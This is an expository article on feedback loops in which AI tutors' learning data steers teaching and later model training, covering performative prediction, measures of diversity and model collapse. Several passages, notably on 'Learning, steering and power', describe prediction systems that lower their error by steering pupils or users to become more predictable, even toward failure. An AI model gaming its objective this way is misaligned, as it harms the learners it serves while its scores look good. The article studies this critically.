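# Feedback Loops When AI-Gathered Learning Data Shapes What Humans Are Taught

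## The loop and its four links

AI tutors and chatbots record how people study, including which questions a pupil tried, how long an answer took, and where the pupil gave up. These records, called learning data, can guide the choice of what to teach next. Teaching changes what people know and write, and some of that writing later becomes training data for new AI systems. These steps form a feedback loop, a process whose output returns as its input. Researchers in education, psychology and machine learning worry that each turn of the loop could narrow the range of tasks pupils are given and, in time, the range of things people know how to do.

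One turn of the loop might go as follows in a class of thirteen-year-olds who practise algebra with an adaptive tutor, a program that chooses each next task from the learner's earlier answers. In half of the problems, pupils do a computation, such as solving 3x + 5 = 20 for x. In the other half, they explain something, such as why Jana is wrong to claim that 4(x + 3) equals 4x + 3. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses both problems as examples of different kinds of mathematical work. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.)

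Suppose that pupils finish nine in ten of the computations and six in ten of the explanations. Explaining takes longer, and free text is harder to mark automatically. The tutor logs completion and favours tasks that pupils complete, so the mix drifts from five computations in every ten problems to nine, without anyone at the school or the company having to decide that explanation matters less. The pupils now write fewer explanations. Some years later they post less worked reasoning on homework forums, and those who become teachers put less of it into their worksheets. When a company then builds a new language model from web text, that text contains fewer explanations of mistakes. The model therefore produces fewer when a teacher asks for practice problems, and the next tutor starts with a mix that already favours computation.

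The story and its numbers are invented, but its last step resembles something Tan and colleagues measured. They asked six language models to write practice problems for 20 units of an American mathematics curriculum and sorted the results by the kind of work each problem required. Computation made up about 81% of the models' problems and 49% of the curriculum's own. Problems like Jana's, which ask a pupil to analyse someone's reasoning, were less than 1% of the models' problems. The models' emphasis on computation did not come from a tutor's log, so the comparison is evidence about where a loop would start but doesn't show whether one is running.

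### Language models and what they learn from

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one word, or piece of a word, at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions of the next word are close to random. Training improves them by adjusting the model's weights, the large set of numbers inside it, over millions of sentences. The trained model gives "right", "around" and "back" each some probability and picks among them partly by chance, so the same question can bring different answers.

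OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gets its training data from the public internet, partner organisations, users, paid trainers and researchers. The datasets contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. Some of the data is synthetic text, meaning text that a model produced. OpenAI makes some of it on purpose, for instance to fill gaps where human examples are scarce. Synthetic text also gets in unintentionally when someone publishes a chatbot's answer on a page that a company later collects.

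Prediction alone need not worsen a tilt in a model's training data. A model that had learned the proportions in its data perfectly, and drew its words in those proportions, would return explanations at the rate they came in, so a loop built on it would carry the tilt forward without adding to it. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, trace homogenization partly to prediction, which they say favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers. But something further has to amplify the common case. One candidate is the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer; Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that this stage reduces variety of style. Another is repeated training on synthetic text; researchers call the resulting loss of quality or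 variety model collapse.

### What each link needs

The loop has four links. AI systems record learning, those records influence teaching, teaching changes what people know and write, and later models train on that writing. If any link breaks, the loop stops.

Recording requires that many people study with AI, that someone keeps the records, and that the records capture something about learning. Many people clearly do study with AI. OpenAI's back-to-school report *Learning Never Stops* (August 2026) counts more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework in the United States at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer. It also counts as many as 70 million conversations a week, across all ages, in which people test what they know. The 460 million and 70 million figures are high points rather than averages, and they can't be added or compared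 because the first counts American messages and the second counts conversations, each of which can contain many messages.

These figures measure use rather than learning. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that it cannot yet tell from homework messages how often pupils are practising and how often they are getting a quick answer. Among the self-testing conversations, 63% included answer-checking, 58% an attempt by the learner and 36% a check for misconceptions, and many included more than one of these. Answer-checking works best when a question has one right answer, so these records probably contain more information about computation than about explanation.

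Better records may be coming. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) describes tools that OpenAI is building to track how learners interact with the model and which cognitive outcomes change over time, including persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving. The company planned large studies of the tools before releasing them widely, and research on a national deployment in Estonia is under way.

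For the records to steer teaching, someone or something has to act on them. *LLMersion* (2026) describes a program that does this automatically for people learning English at home. While the computer is idle at night, the program fetches new texts on topics the learner has rated well, ranks them partly by how densely they reuse words the learner has saved, and rewrites them for reading aloud. If the learner gives no rating, finishing a text counts as a sign of preference, much as completion did for the algebra tutor. Because the program uses only one reader's records to serve that reader, it could narrow that person's reading, but many such programs could just as well pull their readers in different directions. To shift what a whole population learns, one rule has to act on many learners or on their pooled records. People can also do the steering. OpenAI writes that what it observes at its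 workshops for teachers can help its engineers improve tools for schools.

The same log can lead a tutor to change its teaching in different ways, depending on the rule it follows. If pupils abandon explanation problems, a tutor could set more of them, with hints, on the grounds that pupils are weak there. The drift towards computation came from a rule that treated completion as success. The link hardly operates where an examination board or a ministry sets the syllabus regardless of the data.

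Teaching then has to change what pupils know, and the change has to last long enough to appear in what they write outside the lesson. A pupil who gets fewer explanation problems from a tutor may still learn to explain from a teacher, or from a parent who keeps asking why. Long-term observation is scarce. In 2025, Sourati and colleagues listed as an open question whether sustained reliance on language models changes memory and reasoning strategies, and found no longitudinal studies (ones that follow the same people for long periods) to answer it. In *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), OpenAI raised a similar question about its own research, asking how to assess a learner's progress over time and not only on a final exam.

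The training link often fails because most school writing never reaches a training set. Much of it stays on paper or inside a school's own systems. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data from ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT for Teachers, its products for institutions and school staff, but it can train on other users' content unless they opt out. The same explanation may therefore be used for training if typed into a personal account but excluded if typed into a university one, and anyone can collect it if it is posted on a public forum.

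Text written by a model can also reach the next model's training data through web pages, without passing through pupils. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program over almost half a million English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. In a sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The program flagged about 1% of .com pages in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which gives a rough idea of its error rate. By early 2026 the figure for .com was above 9%. On .edu sites, which belong mostly to American colleges and universities, it rose from 0.6% to 1.0%, a change too small to distinguish reliably from error. So far, most AI-written text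 on the web is outside the sites of educational institutions.

### What can narrow

"Narrowing" covers at least four different losses, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Wording narrows when people or models use the same words and phrases. Ideas narrow when fewer distinct claims or approaches circulate, however people phrase them. Beliefs narrow when people come to agree on what is true or worthwhile, for example that mathematics is about getting answers. The range of skills narrows when people can do fewer kinds of thing. For example, a class that solves equations quickly but can no longer explain why a solution fails has lost a skill, even if its vocabulary has grown. Sourati and colleagues use three categories: language, perspective and reasoning. Language corresponds loosely to wording, perspective to beliefs, and reasoning to ideas and skills together.

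Variety in wording and variety in ideas can be lost separately, and in different places. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) sets two findings side by side. Words that ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release, and training models to behave as their developers want reduces the variety of concepts in them. The first finding is about people's wording and the second is about models' ideas. Neither shows whether people now have fewer ideas, since a person can start using the word "delve" without thinking any differently.

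Skills matter most for the algebra class, but they are also the hardest of the four to infer from a text, since a pupil who wrote no explanation may still have been able to give one.

### Measuring variety

Most studies of narrowing compare texts and express the result as a number. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) found about 80 measures under more than 100 names in 188 papers. Three approaches cover most of what a reader needs.

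One measure of word overlap, the Jaccard measure, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Find the area of the square" and "Find the area of the circle" share four words (find, the, area, of) out of six, for a score of 0.67. Higher overlap means less variety. Self-BLEU, a common related measure, compares short runs of words instead of single words and averages the score over all pairs in a collection.

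Word overlap misses paraphrases. "Solve for x" and "Find the value of x" mean the same thing, yet they share one word out of seven and score 0.14. Embeddings are meant to fix this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The usual comparison, cosine similarity, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the length of each list, treated as an arrow in space. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "Solve for x" is (0.8, 0.6), "Find the value of x" is (0.6, 0.8) and "Explain Jana's mistake" is (0.8, −0.6). Each arrow has length 1, so the division changes nothing. The two solving problems score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. "Solve for x" and the explanation problem score 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, and the remaining pair scores 0. The average over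 the three pairs is 0.41, and it would climb towards 1 if every problem asked the pupil to solve for x. One of several flaws in these measures is that you can't tell from the score which difference in meaning produced it.

Entropy measures the variety of problem types. It equals −Σ p ln p, where p is each type's share of the problems and the sum runs over all types. In the algebra class, an even split between computation and explanation gives 0.69, the highest value possible with two types. After the drift to a nine-to-one split, entropy falls to 0.33. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of types, which is easier to interpret. It falls from 2.0 to about 1.4, so although both types remain, the course has little more variety than one with a single type.

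Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied the effective number to ideas. They asked 27 AI systems released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, broke the answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims that meant the same thing, and computed the effective number of groups for each topic. Variety rose from one generation to the next in most model families, which counts against the assumption that models must grow more alike. But even the most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the web pages returned by a plain Google search.

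The three approaches measure different aspects of diversity. Estève and colleagues explain this using a distinction between variety, balance and disparity that Andy Stirling, a scholar of science and technology policy, developed for use in any field from ecology to economics. A forest with twenty species has more variety than one with ten. Three species with 100 animals each are better balanced than three with 150, 100 and 50. Five bird species and five insect species have more disparity, or difference between kinds, than ten insect species. Entropy reflects variety and balance but not disparity, so a worksheet split evenly between adding and subtracting has the same entropy as one split evenly between computing and explaining, although the second is far more demanding for a pupil. Average embedding similarity captures disparity but not the number of kinds. Tan and colleagues therefore report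 word overlap, embedding similarity and the mix of task types side by side, the last of which is the most relevant to the question of skills.

### Evidence for the links

No known study has followed the same pupils, records and models through a full turn of the loop. The existing evidence covers single links or pairs of links. Theorists calculate where a loop would settle if people and models behaved as their equations assume. Computer experiments test the training link, without pupils, by retraining models on their own output. Comparisons of AI-written and human-written teaching material show what a tutor built on today's models would offer. Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI let researchers attribute differences in learning or writing to the AI, usually over hours or weeks. Records from school systems show recording and steering at work on real pupils. Large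 collections of papers, web pages and speech show how human expression has changed since late 2022, but researchers can seldom use them to distinguish what people learned from a chatbot from what they copied from it.

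## Theory: predictions that change what they predict

An AI tutor that predicts what pupils can do, and uses the prediction to choose their tasks, partly causes the results it later records. A prediction is called performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. The mathematics of performative prediction describes a simplified loop in which a system trains on records, someone acts on its predictions, the action changes people, and the system trains again on the new records. It does not cover the longer route, in which pupils' writing reaches later language models through the web.

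Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem of predictions that change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described, so economic forecasting could not work. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, then a graph of one against the other is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge. That line must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. The argument shows that such a forecast exists, but not that a system retraining on its own results will find it.

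### Retraining and the stable point

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, took up that second question. They write θ for the numbers that define a model and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. The rule that leads from each model to its data is the distribution map. A loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ predicts a single record z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

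PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a company releases. When predictions change what they predict, the model's parameters θ affect both its errors and the data it is tested on.

The usual response to shifting data is to retrain. In each round, the developer collects data from D(θ) under the current model, finds the model with the lowest loss on those data, and releases it. A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged. An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there give the developer no reason to change the model, even if another model would do better on the data it would produce.

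An invented example shows both points. A school forecasts the share of pupils who will pass a topic, t, and gives the topic more teaching time when the forecast is higher, because it believes lessons should go where pupils succeed. If the forecast is zero, 20% of pupils pass. Each extra point of forecast adds 0.6 points, so the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.6t. The school starts with a forecast of 0.30, and 38% pass. It retrains its forecasting model on those results and forecasts 0.38, and 42.8% pass. The next round gives 45.7%, and the sequence settles at 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The forecast is then right on average every year, so nobody reading the records would see a reason to change it.

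Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining must settle like this under a condition on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model moves by one unit. They measure the data's movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of earth. In the school, raising the forecast by 0.1 turns six fails in every hundred pupils into passes, so ε is 0.6. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change. The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as the model varies. If ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any start. After k rounds, the distance to that point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the initial distance.

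The reason is easiest to see with the bowl, whose lowest point is the model that retraining picks. Releasing a different model changes the data, and the new data tilt the bowl by at most εβ for each unit of change in the model. The tilt moves the lowest point by at most the tilt divided by γ, which is only a little if the bowl curves steeply. Two models that differ by one unit therefore lead, after one round of retraining, to models that differ by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, every round shrinks the difference. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the school, the gap to the stable point falls each year to 0.6 of its previous size, from 0.2 to 0.12, 0.072 and then 0.043.

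Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if any one of the three conditions is missing. One of their examples applies directly to a school with a cut-off. Suppose the school gives remedial lessons in a topic only when the forecast chance of passing is below one half, and that everyone who gets the lessons passes and everyone else fails. If the forecast is 0, everyone gets the lessons and passes, so the next forecast is 1. Then no one gets the lessons and everyone fails, so the next forecast is 0 again. No forecast is stable. The jump at the cut-off also breaks the condition that Simon's argument needs. Many real programmes have such a cut-off, though few have effects this stark.

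### A more accurate forecast and a worse school

At the stable point the school's forecast is 0.5, and each pupil's result is either 0 or 1, so the forecast is off by 0.5 for every pupil and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the school announces 0 instead, teaching time falls and 20% pass. The forecast is then exactly right for the 80% who fail and wrong by 1 for the rest, so the error is 0.20. Announcing 1 also gives 0.20, because 80% then pass and the forecast is wrong only for the 20% who fail. For any forecast t, the expected error is 0.2 + 0.2t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 0.5, so retraining has led the school to the least accurate forecast it could make.

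A system judged by accuracy scores higher by making pupils more predictable, even if that means they fail. It gets the same score whether its announced prediction leaves one pupil in five passing or four in five.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this shape can occur even under the conditions that guarantee convergence. They also showed that stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss can change with the data. When feedback is weak, the stable point is therefore a good substitute for the optimal one. In the school, feedback is so strong that the bound rules out very little: it allows a gap of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true gap is 0.5.

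The same pull can widen a difference between groups. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. A similar model can describe two sets of pupils who would pass at rates of 0.6 and 0.4, with each rate also shifting by a fifth of the distance between its forecast and one half. Retraining settles on forecasts of 0.625 and 0.375, which match the real pass rates. The most accurate forecasts are 0.667 and 0.333, which produce real pass rates of 0.633 and 0.367. These forecasts exaggerate the gap between the sets, which widens it. They lower squared error by only about 0.001, but minimizing error would still lead to them.

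People who design rewards for forecasters face the same difficulty. A proper scoring rule is a payment under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Most work on such rules assumes that the forecast cannot affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when the assumption fails, proper rules can pay experts to manipulate the world. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial solution. If a forecast has limited influence on a yes-or-no outcome, a designer can choose a rule under which the best-paid report is as close as desired to a forecast that comes true.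 The paper proves this impossible for outcomes with more than two values, so the solution could work for pass or fail but not for grades from A to E.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish self-fulfilling loops, such as a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment, from self-negating ones, such as a forecast of hospital readmission that leads to extra care and so prevents it. The loop in the school above is self-fulfilling. If the school instead gave more time to topics with low forecasts, the pass rate might be 0.8 − 0.6t. Retraining from 0.30 would then give forecasts of 0.62, 0.43 and 0.54 before settling at 0.5. Here 0.5 is also the optimal forecast, while announcing 0 or 1 produces an error of 0.80. When teachers act against the forecast in this way, making pupils more predictable no longer reduces the error.

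### Learning, steering and power

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts to show how a system can reach a low score. The first part is the loss a new model would have on today's data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The second is the change in that loss once the model's release has moved the data, and reducing that is steering. At the school's stable point, half the pupils pass, so a forecast of 0 has a loss of 0.50 on existing records, twice the current 0.25. After release, the loss falls to 0.20, and steering accounts for the whole drop of 0.30.

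A developer who trains only on past records would see the 0.50 and reject the forecast. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) explains that to steer on purpose, a firm needs randomised experiments, tests that compare versions on live users, or an explicit model of how people respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds that an optimal point is hard even to recognise. A developer can check that a model is stable with data from that model alone, but checking that it is optimal means comparing it with what every other model would have produced.

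Steering can also be unplanned. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes recommendation systems that could improve their scores by changing who uses them or what users are like, and warns that changing the training method can expose an incentive that previously had no effect. For example, a tutoring company might run two versions of its tutor in different schools and keep the one that better predicts the next answers of the pupils using it. This test would favour a version that made pupils more alike, and so easier to predict, as readily as one that modelled pupils better.

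A firm's ability to steer people depends on what Hardt and colleagues call its performative power. This is the largest average distance, across the actions open to the firm, between each person's current data and what their data would be if the firm took that action. In the pass-rate example, announcing a forecast of 0 or 1 instead of 0.5 changes the pass rate by 0.3. If no pupil's result changes in the opposite direction, the school's performative power is 0.3 passes per pupil. The benefit of steering cannot exceed a fixed multiple of this power, so a firm with none can do no better than learn from current data.

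In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most power over its users, that personalising decisions increases this power, and that outside options reduce it. Competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes reduces it to zero. This is limited reassurance for education, because the model assumes that people can leave, and a pupil whose school has bought a tutor usually cannot. Adaptive tutors also personalise their teaching, which would increase their power. Finally, the measure describes only one firm at a time. If several tutors favoured computation, as all six language models tested by Tan and colleagues did, a pupil who switched between them would escape each firm's influence but still get mostly computation.

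### When the forecast is meant to be wrong

Some US school districts use early warning systems that estimate each pupil's chance of graduating, so that schools can help those at risk. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2023) use these systems to define a narrower and more tractable case, which they call outcome performativity. The prediction for a pupil can affect whether that pupil graduates, but not the features it was based on, such as earlier test scores. The chance of graduating then depends only on the pupil's features and the prediction or decision the pupil receives.

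Accuracy is a misleading goal here, because a district that helps the right pupils makes its own warnings look mistaken. Suppose a pupil has a 40% chance of graduating without help and a 70% chance with it, and the district helps everyone the system flags as unlikely to graduate. Flagging this pupil is correct 30% of the time, because the pupil then gets help. Predicting graduation is correct 40% of the time, because the pupil gets no help. A system scored on accuracy would therefore predict graduation and leave the pupil worse off. Kim and Perdomo contrast a forecasting loss, which penalises wrong predictions, with a steering loss, which penalises only the failure to graduate. A system scored on the steering loss would flag the pupil.

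They then show that a district does not have to retrain from scratch each time it changes its goal. They prove that a single predictor can supply near-optimal decisions for many goals at once, even contradictory ones, and that the predictor can stay simple however complicated the real process is, provided the goals and decision rules are simple. Their method for learning it needs data in which decisions were assigned to people at random, which a tutor that always follows its own forecast never collects.

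To find out whether predictions change outcomes, researchers need to know both what the system predicted for each person and what happened. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner take this point from earlier work that treats the prediction as one more input, an approach researchers have applied to Wisconsin's dropout warnings. If a tutor's log holds answers but not the forecasts that led to each task, nobody can later separate what pupils found hard from what the tutor predicted they would find hard. Retraining on such data can entrench errors. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites work in which heavy reliance on a model's predictions raised its false alarm rate after it trained on the cases it had judged.

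### Where a loop enters a teaching system

In the pass-rate example, feedback travels only through the exam result. A real tutor has several feedback paths, and they distort different things. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted the loops in 24 papers on automated decisions by the part of the system that the decision affects. Their five types apply to a tutor as follows; the teaching examples are not from the paper.

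| Loop | What the decision changes | How it could appear with a tutor | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Weak readers find the tutor useless and leave, so its records describe strong readers | Some groups go missing from the data |
| Individual | What a person is really like | Pupils who get few explanation problems become worse at explaining | The data are accurate, but they record the effects of earlier treatment |
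| Feature | What the system observes about a person | A pupil who was offered only computation appears to prefer it | The measurement misrepresents the pupil |
| Model | Which records reach the training data | The tutor learns how hard a problem is only if it assigned that problem | Untried tasks go missing from the data |
| Outcome | The result the system is predicting | A low forecast cuts teaching time, and pupils fail | The result reflects the forecast as well as the pupil |

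The difference between the individual loop and the feature loop matters most for judging narrowing. In the algebra class, a fall in recorded explanations might mean that pupils had lost a skill, or only that the tutor had stopped asking them to explain. The log would look the same either way, but a test outside the tutor could distinguish the two. Pagan and colleagues also describe adversarial versions, in which people respond strategically. A student trying to meet a college's entry requirements may become better prepared, which changes the person, or may practise only for the admission test, which changes only the score.

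Their simulations of a recommendation platform with 1,000 users show how differently the loops behave. In the sampling version, users who got no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested of two groups shrank from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed small. In the individual version, recommendations shifted people's interests, and users with middling interest moved towards the extremes. In the feature version, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, and repeated observation corrected the mistake. A feedback loop could similarly help a tutor correct its estimate of a pupil, if the tutor kept offering tasks that could prove the estimate wrong. The simulations use chosen starting values, so they show that each outcome is possible but not how common it is.

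### Learning from people the system has already changed

So far the theory has assumed that the developer sees everyone's data. In practice, a company tests a tutor in some schools, retrains it on their records, and then sells it to other schools. Whether the tutor will work there depends on how well its training sample represents the wider population, and the tutor has already changed that sample. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) proved limits on how far such a model's error can exceed the best achievable error.

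The limits loosen as a larger share of the sample changes in response to predictions. If the data react strongly enough to the model, the limits also loosen exponentially with the number of retraining rounds; if the reaction is weak, the effect of retraining stays bounded. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. So if a tutor greatly changes its pilot pupils, the data from them are less reliable evidence about other pupils.

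In the worst case, the pilot schools and the other schools react in opposite ways. Suppose the tutor predicts that pupils will give up on explanation problems and offers fewer of them. The pilot pupils lose practice and do give up, which confirms the prediction. In other schools, teachers notice the gap and add explanation work, so the prediction turns out wrong. Retraining on the pilot schools would make the model more confident but less accurate. Rodemann and colleagues call this an empirical echo chamber. They advise keeping the model fitted before any of the changes, since it has the tightest guarantee, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people react.

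German employment records illustrate the limits of guarantees about retrained models. Job centres give training places to people with a high predicted risk of staying unemployed, and the training is meant to make the prediction false. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature after 14 days. The calculation guarantees, with 95% probability, that the retrained model's error on the population exceeds its training error by no more than 0.30, on a scale where a coin-toss forecast scores 0.69. Ordinary sampling accounts for 0.01 of that and the changed records for 0.29. The actual increase in error may be much smaller, but a developer can guarantee little after even a small change in the sample.

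*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines the related mistake of training a model once and treating the result as final. The data come from a study of growth-mindset lessons, which encourage pupils to think that ability develops through effort. A model estimates each pupil's chance of reaching an academic threshold, and pupils with low estimates are more likely to get the lessons. Each round supplies 2,000 new records. After one round of training, the usual 95% confidence region contained the stable point in only 80% of 10,000 simulated runs. After 24 rounds, regions that allowed for errors passed on from earlier rounds contained it in 97% of runs.

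The feedback in that experiment was mild. Near the stable point, a change of one unit in the model moved the next model by about 0.13, compared with 0.6 in the pass-rate example. In a synthetic test where the figure was 0.57, regions built after a single round contained the stable point only 4% of the time. Gao and colleagues used real pupils' characteristics but simulated the results, so the 0.13 describes their set-up, not a school. The convergence theorem depends on the strength of the feedback, which they note is generally unknown in applications.

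### Accuracy and breadth

Two features of the theory limit what we can learn from it about human knowledge. The first is that in the basic framework, people respond to each model as if it were the first one ever released, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. But a class that spent three years on computation will react differently to a new tutor from a class that did not. Later versions, including that of Rodemann and colleagues, let current data depend on past data, though they still follow a single population from round to round rather than a generation that grows up to teach the next.

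The second is the quantity that the theory tracks. Performative risk measures loss, not the range of things people know. Suppose the pass-rate rule applies to two topics, solving equations and explaining mistakes. In a school where the system forecasts success in both, 80% of students pass each topic, and the combined error is 0.40. In a school where it forecasts success in solving and failure in explaining, 80% pass the first and 20% pass the second, and the combined error is also 0.40. The two schools are equally good by the measure that the system is trying to reduce.

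A limit on teaching time makes the problem worse. Suppose the school has a fixed number of lessons to divide, so the two forecasts must add up to 1. An even split gives pass rates of 50% in each topic and a combined error of 0.50. Putting all the lessons into solving equations gives pass rates of 80% and 20%, which have the same average, but lowers the error to 0.40. A system that chose the most accurate forecasts would therefore drop explanation from the timetable. If the school instead gave time to the topics with low forecasts, the even split would be the most accurate choice, so the narrowing depends on both the target and the rule for acting on it. A developer could add a penalty for uneven pass rates to the loss, much as Kim and Perdomo's steering loss penalises failure to graduate. The system would then need records of how well pupils explain, including pupils it had stopped asking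 for explanations.

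## Theory and computer experiments: models trained on model-made text

Researchers test the loop's last step, in which new models are trained on existing writing, by repeatedly retraining a model on its own output and measuring what it loses. They disagree about what counts as model collapse and how likely it is in practice.

### Nine generations of a small model

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers started with OPT-125m, a Meta language model with about 125 million weights, small even at the time. They fine-tuned it (continued its training on a narrower body of text) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and used the model to continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new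 dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model only on those continuations, used it to generate another dataset, and repeated the process up to generation nine.

The researchers scored each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations, so the typical probability of the right token fell from 5% to 3.6%. The same paper gives 34 for the first fine-tuned model without explaining the difference, so these figures are only a rough guide. Performance declined only slightly when each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles.

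The samples changed more dramatically than the scores. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, generation 0 produced a muddled paragraph about revival architecture. Generation 1 wrote about St Peter's Basilica and the popes, generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition is a common fault in text generation, so Shumailov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a penalty for repeated phrases. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, which suggests that repetition was a symptom of the decline rather than its cause.

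They also used the first model to score the text of later ones. More and more of that text had a high probability under the first model, but a small remainder was text it would almost never have produced. The later models had lost variety and also made new errors of their own.

Several design choices favoured collapse. Each generation trained only on the previous one's output, and that output was produced with beam search, which keeps the five most promising continuations at each step instead of picking words by chance. Beam search drops unlikely wording even when a model has learned how often that wording should appear.

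### Why rare material disappears first

Even a model that learned perfectly would lose some of the variety in its data. Shumailov and colleagues consider a model that reproduces the proportions in its data exactly and draws each new dataset at random. Suppose one of the 1,000 practice problems in a dataset is of an unusual kind. The chance that the next 1,000 problems include none of that kind is 0.999^1000, or 37%, and once the kind is gone, later models cannot produce it again. If ten of the 1,000 problems were of that kind, the chance of losing it in one step would be only 0.004%.

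The process stops only when a single kind is left, and the chance that a given kind survives equals its original share. In the algebra class with nine computations to one explanation, such a loop would end with only computations nine times in ten and only explanations one time in ten. The average mix across many runs would stay the same, but each run would lose variety.

Variety shrinks more slowly in a larger dataset. With 1,000 problems per generation, two problems drawn from the new generation have a 1 in 1,000 chance of tracing back to the same problem in the old one. The probability that two random problems differ in kind therefore falls by a thousandth of its value each generation, and halving it would take about 690 generations. Real training sets hold trillions of tokens, so chance alone would hardly affect common material. Rare material, such as a local method of long division or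 a proof that one teacher posted, is at risk because it appears on only a handful of pages.

The spread of a quantity shrinks in a similar way. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation estimates the average and variance of its data from a fixed number of samples, the variance converges to zero, even though each estimate is unbiased. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors shrinks it. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance.

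Real models lose rare material faster than they would by chance alone, because a model may be too simple to represent its data or training may miss the best fit. Temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely next words, also matters. Suppose two words could come next, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At temperature 1, the rarer word appears on average once in 10 draws. At temperature 0.3, the program raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescales, so the rarer word appears about once in 1,500. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how low temperature prunes rare events from generated text, which then becomes the next training set. Low temperature can therefore amplify common cases even though prediction alone need not.

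### Replacing old data or keeping it

The experiment in *Nature* discarded most or all of the old data in each round. Estimating an average shows how much that choice matters. Suppose a model has to learn the average length of pupils' explanations, which is 40 words. Lengths have a standard deviation σ of 20 words, and each generation adds n = 100 explanations. The first model averages 100 human ones. Its estimate m₁ has a random error e₁ with variance σ²/n = 400/100 = 4, so it is typically off by 2 words. The model then produces 100 explanations whose lengths vary around m₁, again with a standard deviation of 20 words.

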